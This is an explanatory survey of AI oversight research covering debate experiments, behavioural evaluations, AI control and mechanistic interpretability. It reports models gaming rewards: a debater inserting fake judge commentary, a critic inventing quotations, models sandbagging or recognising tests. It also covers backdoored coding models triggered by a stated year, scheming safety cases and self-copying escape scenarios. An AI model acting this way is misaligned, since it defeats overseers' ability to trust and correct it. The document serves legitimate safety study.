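The first test, in 2018, used pictures of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels and made it the judge. Two debaters could see the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent after a debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from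 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. When the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of six-pixel debates. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about a pixel's colour. They were also search programs, so the test showed that honesty was a good strategy in this game but not that neural networks would learn it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate in ordinary language. Two language models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Model judges did so 76 per cent of the time, compared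 with 48 per cent. The experiment also included "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an answer that might be right or wrong while the judge asked questions. With consultancy, human judges were correct 78 per cent of the time and model judges 54 per cent. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultant was.

Those debaters had a text that the judge lacked, so they may have helped mainly by finding the right passages. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions per task. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters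 saw, debate gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone. Going from one round of argument to three made no significant difference.

### What changed in 2026

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, let a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and asked a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, to judge whether the solution was right. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal importance to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by about 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions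 and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that more capable models benefit more.

All these experiments told existing models to debate. The original proposal was to train models by debate, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Alice solved a mathematics problem, Bob criticised the solution, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice with the judge but without Bob. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

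Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Before training was a third complete, about 90 per cent of Alice's solutions contained commentary written as if it came from the judge or from Bob. Alice's reward kept rising as accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice kept her gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers directly. Avoiding the decline matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

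Bob's conduct was less encouraging. The instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely conceded anything, since he earned more by attacking. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the judge was weakened, Bob invented quotations and errors. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

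By late 2026, debate training had worked once under fairly realistic conditions, on mathematics, with carefully adjusted rules. The experiments have barely tested the long sequences of moves, like the ten halvings above, that make debate so powerful in theory. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing. The 2026 training experiment did find that a rebuttal from Alice helped a weakened judge, but in a debate of only three turns. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns, whereas people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points. Current results therefore support having a second model criticise the first, but they give little evidence about whether a person could supervise a far more capable system through a long debate.

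### Can a debater talk the judge out of the truth?

Debate trains models to be convincing, which is alarming if people are easy to convince of falsehoods. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But an AI that is good at changing minds isn't necessarily good at convincing people of falsehoods. Debate's success depends on whether a persuasive liar can beat an equally persuasive opponent who tells the truth.

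Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 human judgments about unfamiliar science and technology. They gave roughly half the judges a false belief about the general topic at the start. Judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. Debate could therefore sometimes correct people who began with a false belief. But random guessing between the two options would have scored 50 per cent, and more than four in ten judges were still wrong after the debate.

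Weighting and combining several people's votes raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had suggested in 2018 that panels of judges might reduce bias. But discussion among judges was riskier. When Carro and colleagues formed panels of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer did. In more varied panels, the pattern reversed.

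Model judges gained less from debate than people did. In one test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. This complicates training on large numbers of debates, because developers would need to automate the judging.

### What debate's proponents expected, and what else they wanted

The 2018 proposal made conditional, undated predictions. Its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both debaters would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, and the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained without safety measures. The reading-comprehension results fit the central claim, but obfuscated arguments are a clear exception to it. Bob's fabrications are only partial evidence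 against the hope that training will make both debaters honest. His reward gave him no reason to agree with Alice, whereas the 2018 rules would have allowed him to agree.

In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving also said he expected "no magic" in decision making, meaning that someone much smarter who reached a better answer should be able to explain it to him somehow. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's suspicion that an advanced system's thoughts would be too alien to understand. Irving acknowledged that a debater's arguments might not be its real reasons. The same problem arises when a model's written reasoning is used as evidence about the model. By 2026 he was more worried. He thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years, and that no existing oversight method was sure to work at that level.

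The 2018 paper that proposed debate begins with tasks that are too complicated for people to judge. That problem would remain if networks were easy to read, so opacity was not the main reason for the proposal. Someone who could follow every thought behind a thousand-page proof might still not know whether the proof was right. Irving also hoped that debate could correct human prejudice. He mentioned an experiment in which employers were less likely to respond to a résumé when the applicant's name sounded black, and suggested that an AI system could warn a judge about such a bias. Debate was also attractive because it places no restriction on a network's design, so developers wouldn't have to give up performance to use it.

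Debate's inventors also suggested using the network's internals, by giving each debater the activations from its opponent's earlier turns. They thought this would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The opposing AI system would interpret the activations, so no person would have to. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* likewise suggests that reading a model's internals could help AI systems check one another. Amodei, who co-wrote the debate proposal, later became one of the most prominent advocates of understanding networks from the inside. Irving expects the leading companies to combine scalable oversight with character training and monitoring of models' behavior and internals.

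## Behavioural evaluation and AI control

Debate might give developers more accurate grades to train on, but a model can earn good grades and still have aims that nobody has noticed. Behavioural evaluation, which tests a model by observing what it does in chosen situations, gives developers evidence for deciding whether to release it. AI control aims to prevent serious harm even if the model has bad aims that the tests missed. Neither requires knowing what a particular weight or activation means.

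### From the test to the world

When a model behaves well on a sample of inputs that testers think resembles real use, they infer that it will behave well in real use too. This inference can be wrong if the model relies on a shortcut that the sample doesn't expose.

Barez and colleagues describe other ways behavioural evaluation can fail. Models train on so much of the web that it is hard to keep test questions out of the training data, and even one copy of a test can inflate a score. Models reach the top score on many tests long before they have the broader ability testers care about. If developers update a model after release, their results apply to a version that no longer runs. Some models recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

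A model may also misbehave only under a condition that the testers never try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes an experiment by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained coding models to insert security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Further training in being helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the behaviour. Testers who always gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Hubinger's team planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces something similar.

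### What a model can do and what it would do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from several AI companies and universities, distinguishes tests for dangerous capabilities from tests of whether a model is inclined to use them. Hubinger defines the distinction precisely in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), where a capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, and an alignment evaluation tests under what circumstances it would try. For example, testers might check whether a model could copy itself to other computers, or whether it ever would without being told to.

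*PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous tools and were under pressure. It found that general capability was "largely decoupled" from the tendency to behave safely.

Capability is easier to test. If a model completes a task, it is capable of doing it. A failure is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or may be doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can reduce the ambiguity by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on examples of the task done well. This should train away any sandbagging, so a model that still fails after plenty of good examples probably lacks the ability. Training by trial and error gives weaker evidence, because it can reward only what the model tries.

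Fine-tuning doesn't help measure a model's inclinations in the same way, because training a model to attempt something changes what it is inclined to do. Without that training, a model that can recognise the test can give answers that don't reflect its inclinations. Hubinger therefore thinks that a reliable test of alignment will need evidence from inside the model, but admits that nobody yet knows how to measure whether such evidence amounts to understanding.

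Some experimental evidence supports the claim about capability. In a study that Shah and colleagues describe, researchers trained a strong model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. Hubinger expects capability tests that use fine-tuning to stay trustworthy until models are "well into the superhuman capability regime", because to resist the training, a model would have to predict and manipulate how gradient descent changes its weights.

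Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns of "more boring failures". A model might do a task best in an inhuman way, so human demonstrations would teach it a worse method than the one it already has. There may also be too few examples for the training to work. In either case, testers would underestimate the model even if it wasn't deceiving them, and Hubinger's forecast could fail much earlier than expected.

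### A safety case that ignores the model's aims

Companies in several dangerous industries write a safety case before they operate a system. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, adapt the idea to scheming, which they define as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. They split the risk into three factors:

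P(scheming causes serious harm) = P(model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes serious harm, if it does)

Developers who know nothing about a model's aims can assume the worst and set the first two factors to 1. If tests of the model's abilities justify setting the last factor to 1 in 1,000, the total is at most 1 in 1,000. Developers therefore don't need to know the model's aims if its abilities are limited enough. Balesni and colleagues warn that any numbers would currently be badly calibrated, so the formula is more useful for organising an argument than for calculating a risk.

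*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers could argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. The developers first list the ways in which the model, or someone using it, might cause one. For example, AI systems could survive on the internet, copying themselves and earning money until they had substantial resources. Testing this directly would be reckless, so testers choose a safer and easier "proxy task", such as having the model open an account without help on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. A model that can't do this even after fine-tuning is unlikely to manage the rest. If it also fails at much easier versions, the developers have a margin of safety in case someone later improves the model or the software around it.

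The argument depends on a complete list of dangers, and Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for making sure the list is complete. A test may also be too artificial to predict what a model can do over weeks of work with real people. Safety engineers have raised a related complaint. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that engineers usually list the hazards first and then argue that each has a sufficient remedy, and calls it surprising that an argument from inability to scheme didn't start this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds core problems in how AI developers understand safety cases, and tries to fix them with methods from established safety engineering.

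### How long incapability can last

The people who developed capability-based safety cases expected them to stop working as AI systems became more capable. Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would rely first on inability, then on control, then on evidence that a model is trustworthy, and eventually on the judgement of trusted AI advisers. They thought capability tests could give strong assurance about weak systems but would scale poorly, since an AI system able to do half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) made the same forecast and noted that the later kinds of argument lacked well-established methods. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that arguments from inability "may stop applying soon".

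These forecasts gave no dates, but the change has begun. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The models may not have been able to give such help, but the companies could no longer rely on a claim that they couldn't. The argument that a model is unable to cause harm may hold for longer when the model would be acting on its own initiative. Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned model would also need to understand its situation and act subtly enough to hide its aims, although they expect tests for these abilities to stop being reassuring before tests for specific dangers do.

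### Assuming that the model has bad aims

Once a model is capable of serious harm, developers can try to make sure that it would fail if it tried to cause any. An inability argument concerns what the model could do without restrictions, while a control argument concerns what it could do with them. Banks use similar restrictions on their staff. They can't read an employee's mind, so they limit what any one person can do and keep records, even for employees who are almost certainly honest. Shah and colleagues likewise propose treating an AI system as an "untrusted insider", as a second line of defence in case their attempts to train a well-meaning model fail.

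Researchers assume bad aims as a precaution, not because they think most models are plotting. The assumption makes safety depend less on Yudkowsky's question of whether a model is planning to kill us, which researchers can't yet answer. But the case for control is more optimistic than Yudkowsky's view in one respect, because it assumes there will be a period when AI systems are extremely useful but people can still contain them.

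The strategic case for AI control rests on the period when the first transformative AIs are in use. In passages that John Wentworth quotes in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), proponents say that companies could control "early transformatively useful AIs" without any fundamental research breakthrough. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a leading proponent, argues that scheming is the main plausible way for the first such systems to cause a catastrophe. If companies can prevent such a catastrophe, they could use these systems for safety research, including research on aligning their more powerful successors.

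Control's proponents don't expect it to work forever. In the replies to Wentworth's essay, one of them quotes an earlier statement that once AI systems are "wildly superintelligent", safety will be impossible without alignment or some other strategy that isn't black-box. Control needs the gap in ability between overseers and the systems they oversee to stay fairly small. Shlegeris thinks control would probably still reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, but admits the phrase is vague. Clymer and colleagues expect control to scale further than inability, but doubt that human testers could anticipate everything a superhuman system might try. Shah and colleagues say that inability and control together will "likely prove insufficient for highly capable AI systems".

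### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Companies often let outside auditors only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this falls short. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss rare failures or hidden triggers. They can't tell whether the model gave a good answer itself or a separate filter removed a bad one. Developers who know the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. A hiring system might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

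With white-box access, auditors can use the weights to search for failures more efficiently, study the mechanisms behind them, and fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

Much of this would be useful even if networks stayed inscrutable. Auditors can fine-tune a model, or calculate which change to an input would most affect its output, without knowing what a weight means. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, so the capability tests that Hubinger trusts most, which use fine-tuning, already require more access than an ordinary user has. Casper and colleagues' argument is a strong objection to restricting auditors' access, but a much weaker objection to judging models by their behaviour.

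*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Querying an AI system repeatedly is easy, the method works whatever the system's internal structure, and the results show how the system really behaves, though only on the inputs the auditors try. The paper also notes that black-box access avoids some risks of deeper access, such as leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface or in a secure room, under legal agreements, without being able to copy the model.

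Casper and colleagues also cite Google's lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021. Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Even if it were true, it would have little bearing on neural networks, because most of what a network has learned is in its weights, not its source code.

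### What happens after control?

Wentworth accepts that control might stop early AI systems from scheming, but thinks most of the danger comes from the stronger systems that follow. In the scenario that worries Wentworth most, a company asks an early system how to align a superintelligence. The system produces "slop", work that looks good but is wrong, even though it isn't scheming. The company can't safely test the answer, because that would mean building the superintelligence. The researchers think they have solved the problem and build it anyway. A perfect tool for reading the early system's aims wouldn't prevent this, since an honest system can also be wrong.

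Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits, but a poor argument for giving it less than, say, 20 per cent of safety research effort. He argued that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seems valuable under many assumptions about what comes later. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of control, but not getting it out of systems that are merely mistaken. Eight months later Wentworth wrote that they had identified their disagreement as being about how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, and that neither had argued this in depth.

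One reader tried to settle the matter with invented numbers, giving early AI a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99 per cent risk. The chance of surviving both is then 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. If a billion dollars for control halved the risk from early AI, that chance would rise to 0.95 per cent. If a billion for alignment cut the risk from superintelligence to 98 per cent, it would rise to 1.8 per cent. The reader concluded that both were worth funding, but on these figures the alignment money improves the chance of survival by 18 times as much, which rather supports Wentworth. The order reverses if superintelligence is less dangerous. If its risk is 20 per cent, halving the risk from early AI raises survival from 72 to 76 per cent, while taking one point off the risk from superintelligence raises it only to 72.9. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how dangerous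 people expect superintelligence to be.

Other critics asked how the time gained through control would be used. If companies use controlled AI systems to speed up all research, they may build superintelligence sooner without alignment getting any closer to catching up. These critics think control needs to come with a plan to pause AI development. Another critic worried that preventing small disasters would remove the warnings that might prompt people to act before a large one.

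Proponents answered that control "isn't a complete game plan" and that they have never recommended it alone. They also say that companies should be very wary of building wildly superintelligent systems. One described a plan to build AI systems that are not superintelligent but are trustworthy and capable enough to take over from all the humans working on safety. This brings back the problem that control was supposed to postpone, because someone has to establish that those systems are trustworthy.

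### Why choose these methods, apart from opacity?

The most common reason is a shortage of time. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want "anytime" methods, which a company could quickly add to the way it already builds models. They think slower research, such as the theory of agents, is worth funding, but they leave it out of their main plan. They also assume that abilities will grow without very large sudden jumps, which would let developers test each safety measure on current models and correct it before the next ones arrive. Behavioural tests suit this approach because they are easy to repeat and give immediate results.

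People would still need capability tests even if they could read networks perfectly, because a criminal can misuse a model that has no bad aims of its own. The case for AI control depends more directly on networks being opaque, because developers who could verify that a model's aims were good would have much less reason to treat it as an untrusted insider.

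## The bet on reverse-engineering networks

Researchers in AI control treat a model as an untrusted insider because nobody can check its aims. Chris Olah, Amodei and others want to make checking them possible through mechanistic interpretability. They agree that networks are opaque now but think they don't have to stay that way.

### Why Olah expected to succeed

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Hubinger wrote in 2019 after long exchanges with Olah, reports that Olah, unlike many people in AI safety, believed very strong interpretability was possible. Olah compared the work to running a compiler backwards. A compiler turns code that programmers can read into machine instructions, and Olah wanted to turn a trained network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the large program at the core of many operating systems. But Olah thought it could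 be faithful to the network, and that people could produce it if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

This confidence came from image classifiers. Amodei describes a neuron that detects cars partly by responding to active wheel detectors below the body of the car. Olah had also noticed that better classifiers tended to have clearer concepts. He thought this was because weak networks lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use confused ones instead. He therefore expected networks to become easier to read until they reached roughly human ability, and then harder, as their concepts became precise but alien. Yudkowsky also expects alien thoughts, so he and Olah disagree partly about when they will appear. If Olah is right, the method would start to become less effective at about the point where AI systems became most dangerous, although Hubinger thought that overseers with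 AI assistance might still keep up.

A large model may have far more parts than anyone could study one at a time. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that the parts will be organised like the entries in a large database. Some neurons in language models, for instance, seem to follow the pattern "word X in language Y", so one description covers many of them. Similar parts also recur in different image classifiers. If the same is true of language models, researchers could reuse much of what they learned from one model when studying the next.

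### A check that does not depend on behaviour

Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He wants a "brain scan" that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. Such a scan could distinguish the three models described earlier, which behave identically in training but have different aims.

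The scan is useful only if training hasn't taught the model to pass it. Amodei compares it to a test set, the examples that developers keep out of training to measure what a model has learned. He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train production models on interpretability results. They should also avoid consulting the scan too often while they adjust a model, because every adjustment leaks a little information about the test into the training. This is close to Yudkowsky's warning about training against a detector, but Amodei is much more optimistic about the detectors.

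In 2019 Olah had listed four uses for interpretability, one of which was giving a model feedback on its internal reasoning. This would be like asking students to show their work, though he saw a risk that the model would only learn to look transparent. By Amodei's standard, this use would undermine auditing a model before release, which Olah considered the most important use. Olah's team at OpenAI practised auditing with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to work out the change from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes.

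The most ambitious goal was to justify claims such as "a model will never lie". No set of tests can justify this claim, because the model may lie on an input that nobody tried. Olah hoped that a complete list of a model's features, the properties it represents internally, would let researchers reason about all its behaviour at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the list could include features related to deception, since a model that represents the world will probably represent deception too. Researchers would try to show that those features play no part in certain computations.

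Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had "a significant chance of not working". It is demanding because the list of features has to be complete, since a feature that researchers missed could be the one that mattered.

### Features and polysemantic neurons

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues say that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They divide reverse engineering into three steps. The first is to break the network into parts, and choosing those parts turned out to be hard. The second is to propose what each part does, and the third is to test the proposals.

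Neurons were the obvious unit to study, and some do have a clear meaning. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

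Researchers therefore look for features in combinations of neurons. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations are 1,000 numbers, which give a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. They think each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the point moves further in that direction when the feature is more active. Some evidence comes from the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives approximately the list for "queen".

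According to the superposition hypothesis, a network layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. If every direction had to be at right angles to all the others, the layer could hold only as many features as it had neurons. The hypothesis would also explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron would contribute to many features.

### Three features in two neurons

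The smallest interesting example stores three features, A, B and C, in two neurons. Each feature is either off (0) or on (1). Their directions point 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle seen from its centre:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The neurons' activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are on. In this example an activation can be negative. To read a feature back, multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, add the two results, and change a negative total to zero. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the whole process is

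x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the features that are really on, W holds the three directions, x′ lists the readings, and ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. The constant b is zero in this example.

| Features on | Activations of the two neurons | Readings before the cut | Final readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
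| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the overlap between directions produces only negative errors, which the network removes by setting negative values to zero. When two are on, each reads as half its true value. When all three are on, they cancel out and the network loses them. So the scheme works only when features are rarely on together.

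If each feature is on independently for 1 input in 100, only about 3 inputs in 10,000 have more than one feature on. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C would be wrong whenever C was on, which is 100 inputs in 10,000. If we measure error by squaring the difference between each reading and the true value, the average error is 0.01 for ignoring C and about 0.00015 for the triangle. If each feature is on half the time, the triangle does slightly worse, with an average error of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for ignoring C.

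Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks on artificial data. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important ones when all five were usually active. When features were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to calculate with more features than they had neurons, so superposition can support calculation as well as storage. These networks were tiny and the researchers had chosen the features themselves, so finding out whether large language models work this way requires separate tests.

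### Could designers avoid the problem?

A network without superposition might be much easier to understand, which was roughly what MIRI had wanted from a new kind of AI. Bricken and colleagues tried to train such networks by making very few neurons active at once, in some cases only one. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explain why with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word.

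If the neuron is on only for A, the network is certain in that quarter of cases and has to guess among three words in the others:

average loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words:

average loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's architecture would not make all its neurons readable. Their argument applies only to networks trained to predict words with this loss, so it doesn't rule out every transparent design. But it shows that one natural way of building a readable language model fails because of how the model is trained, not because researchers made too little effort.

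### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The alternative is to train an ordinary model and untangle its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second, smaller network, does this by rewriting activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used one on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

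The autoencoder has two layers. An encoder takes the model's activations, x, and calculates how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and cᵢ is a constant. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, in those amounts:

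x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make this loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the feature activations small and the directions long.

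The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the two neurons have activations of 1 and 0. Feature A at strength 1 reproduces these activations exactly, but other combinations do too, such as A at 1.5 with B and C at 0.5 each, or A at 3 with B and C at 2 each, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The first term of the loss is zero in all three cases, but the penalties are λ, 2.5λ and 7λ respectively, so training pushes toward using A alone.

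Searching for the sparsest explanation would also recover A and B correctly when both are on, which the simple reading could not do. But such searches are very slow for large dictionaries, and an autoencoder's encoder has to produce its answer in a single step. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker autoencoder partly because it is fast, but also because the model can't run a long search on its own activations, so a more powerful method might find features that the model can't use.

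Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a layer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion examples and dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They labelled each feature by looking at the text that activated it most, and used another Claude model to rate how well the label fitted. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When Anthropic increased that feature's activation, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

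On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The rebuilt activations left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the originals unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of features were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones. Amodei credits the team with finding more than 30 million features, which seems to include the dead ones, and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the dictionary was far from the complete list that Olah wanted.

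The team also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading too much into them. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the model does with a feature.

### From features to circuits

A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation. The car detector and its wheel detectors form a simple circuit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) described a method for finding circuits in language models and drawing them as diagrams called attribution graphs.

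Most language models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one word to another, and the layers between them process the information at each word. The researchers train a "transcoder" to imitate these processing layers. Like a sparse autoencoder's, its loss combines an error term with a penalty for using features. But a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons.

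Replacing those neurons with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. These changes force the replacement's output to match the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

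The next step is to calculate how much each feature contributes to the others:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × connecting weight

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and connects to a "Texas" feature with a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 to the total that determines whether "Texas" becomes active. A graph of all these contributions can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential features. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the explanation. The smaller graph may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so people then sort the features into groups.

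The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the copy might reach the same answer in a different way. To test it, the researchers change features in the original and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also linked Dallas to Austin more directly. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

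The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and changing them changed the line's last word. The model seemed to choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

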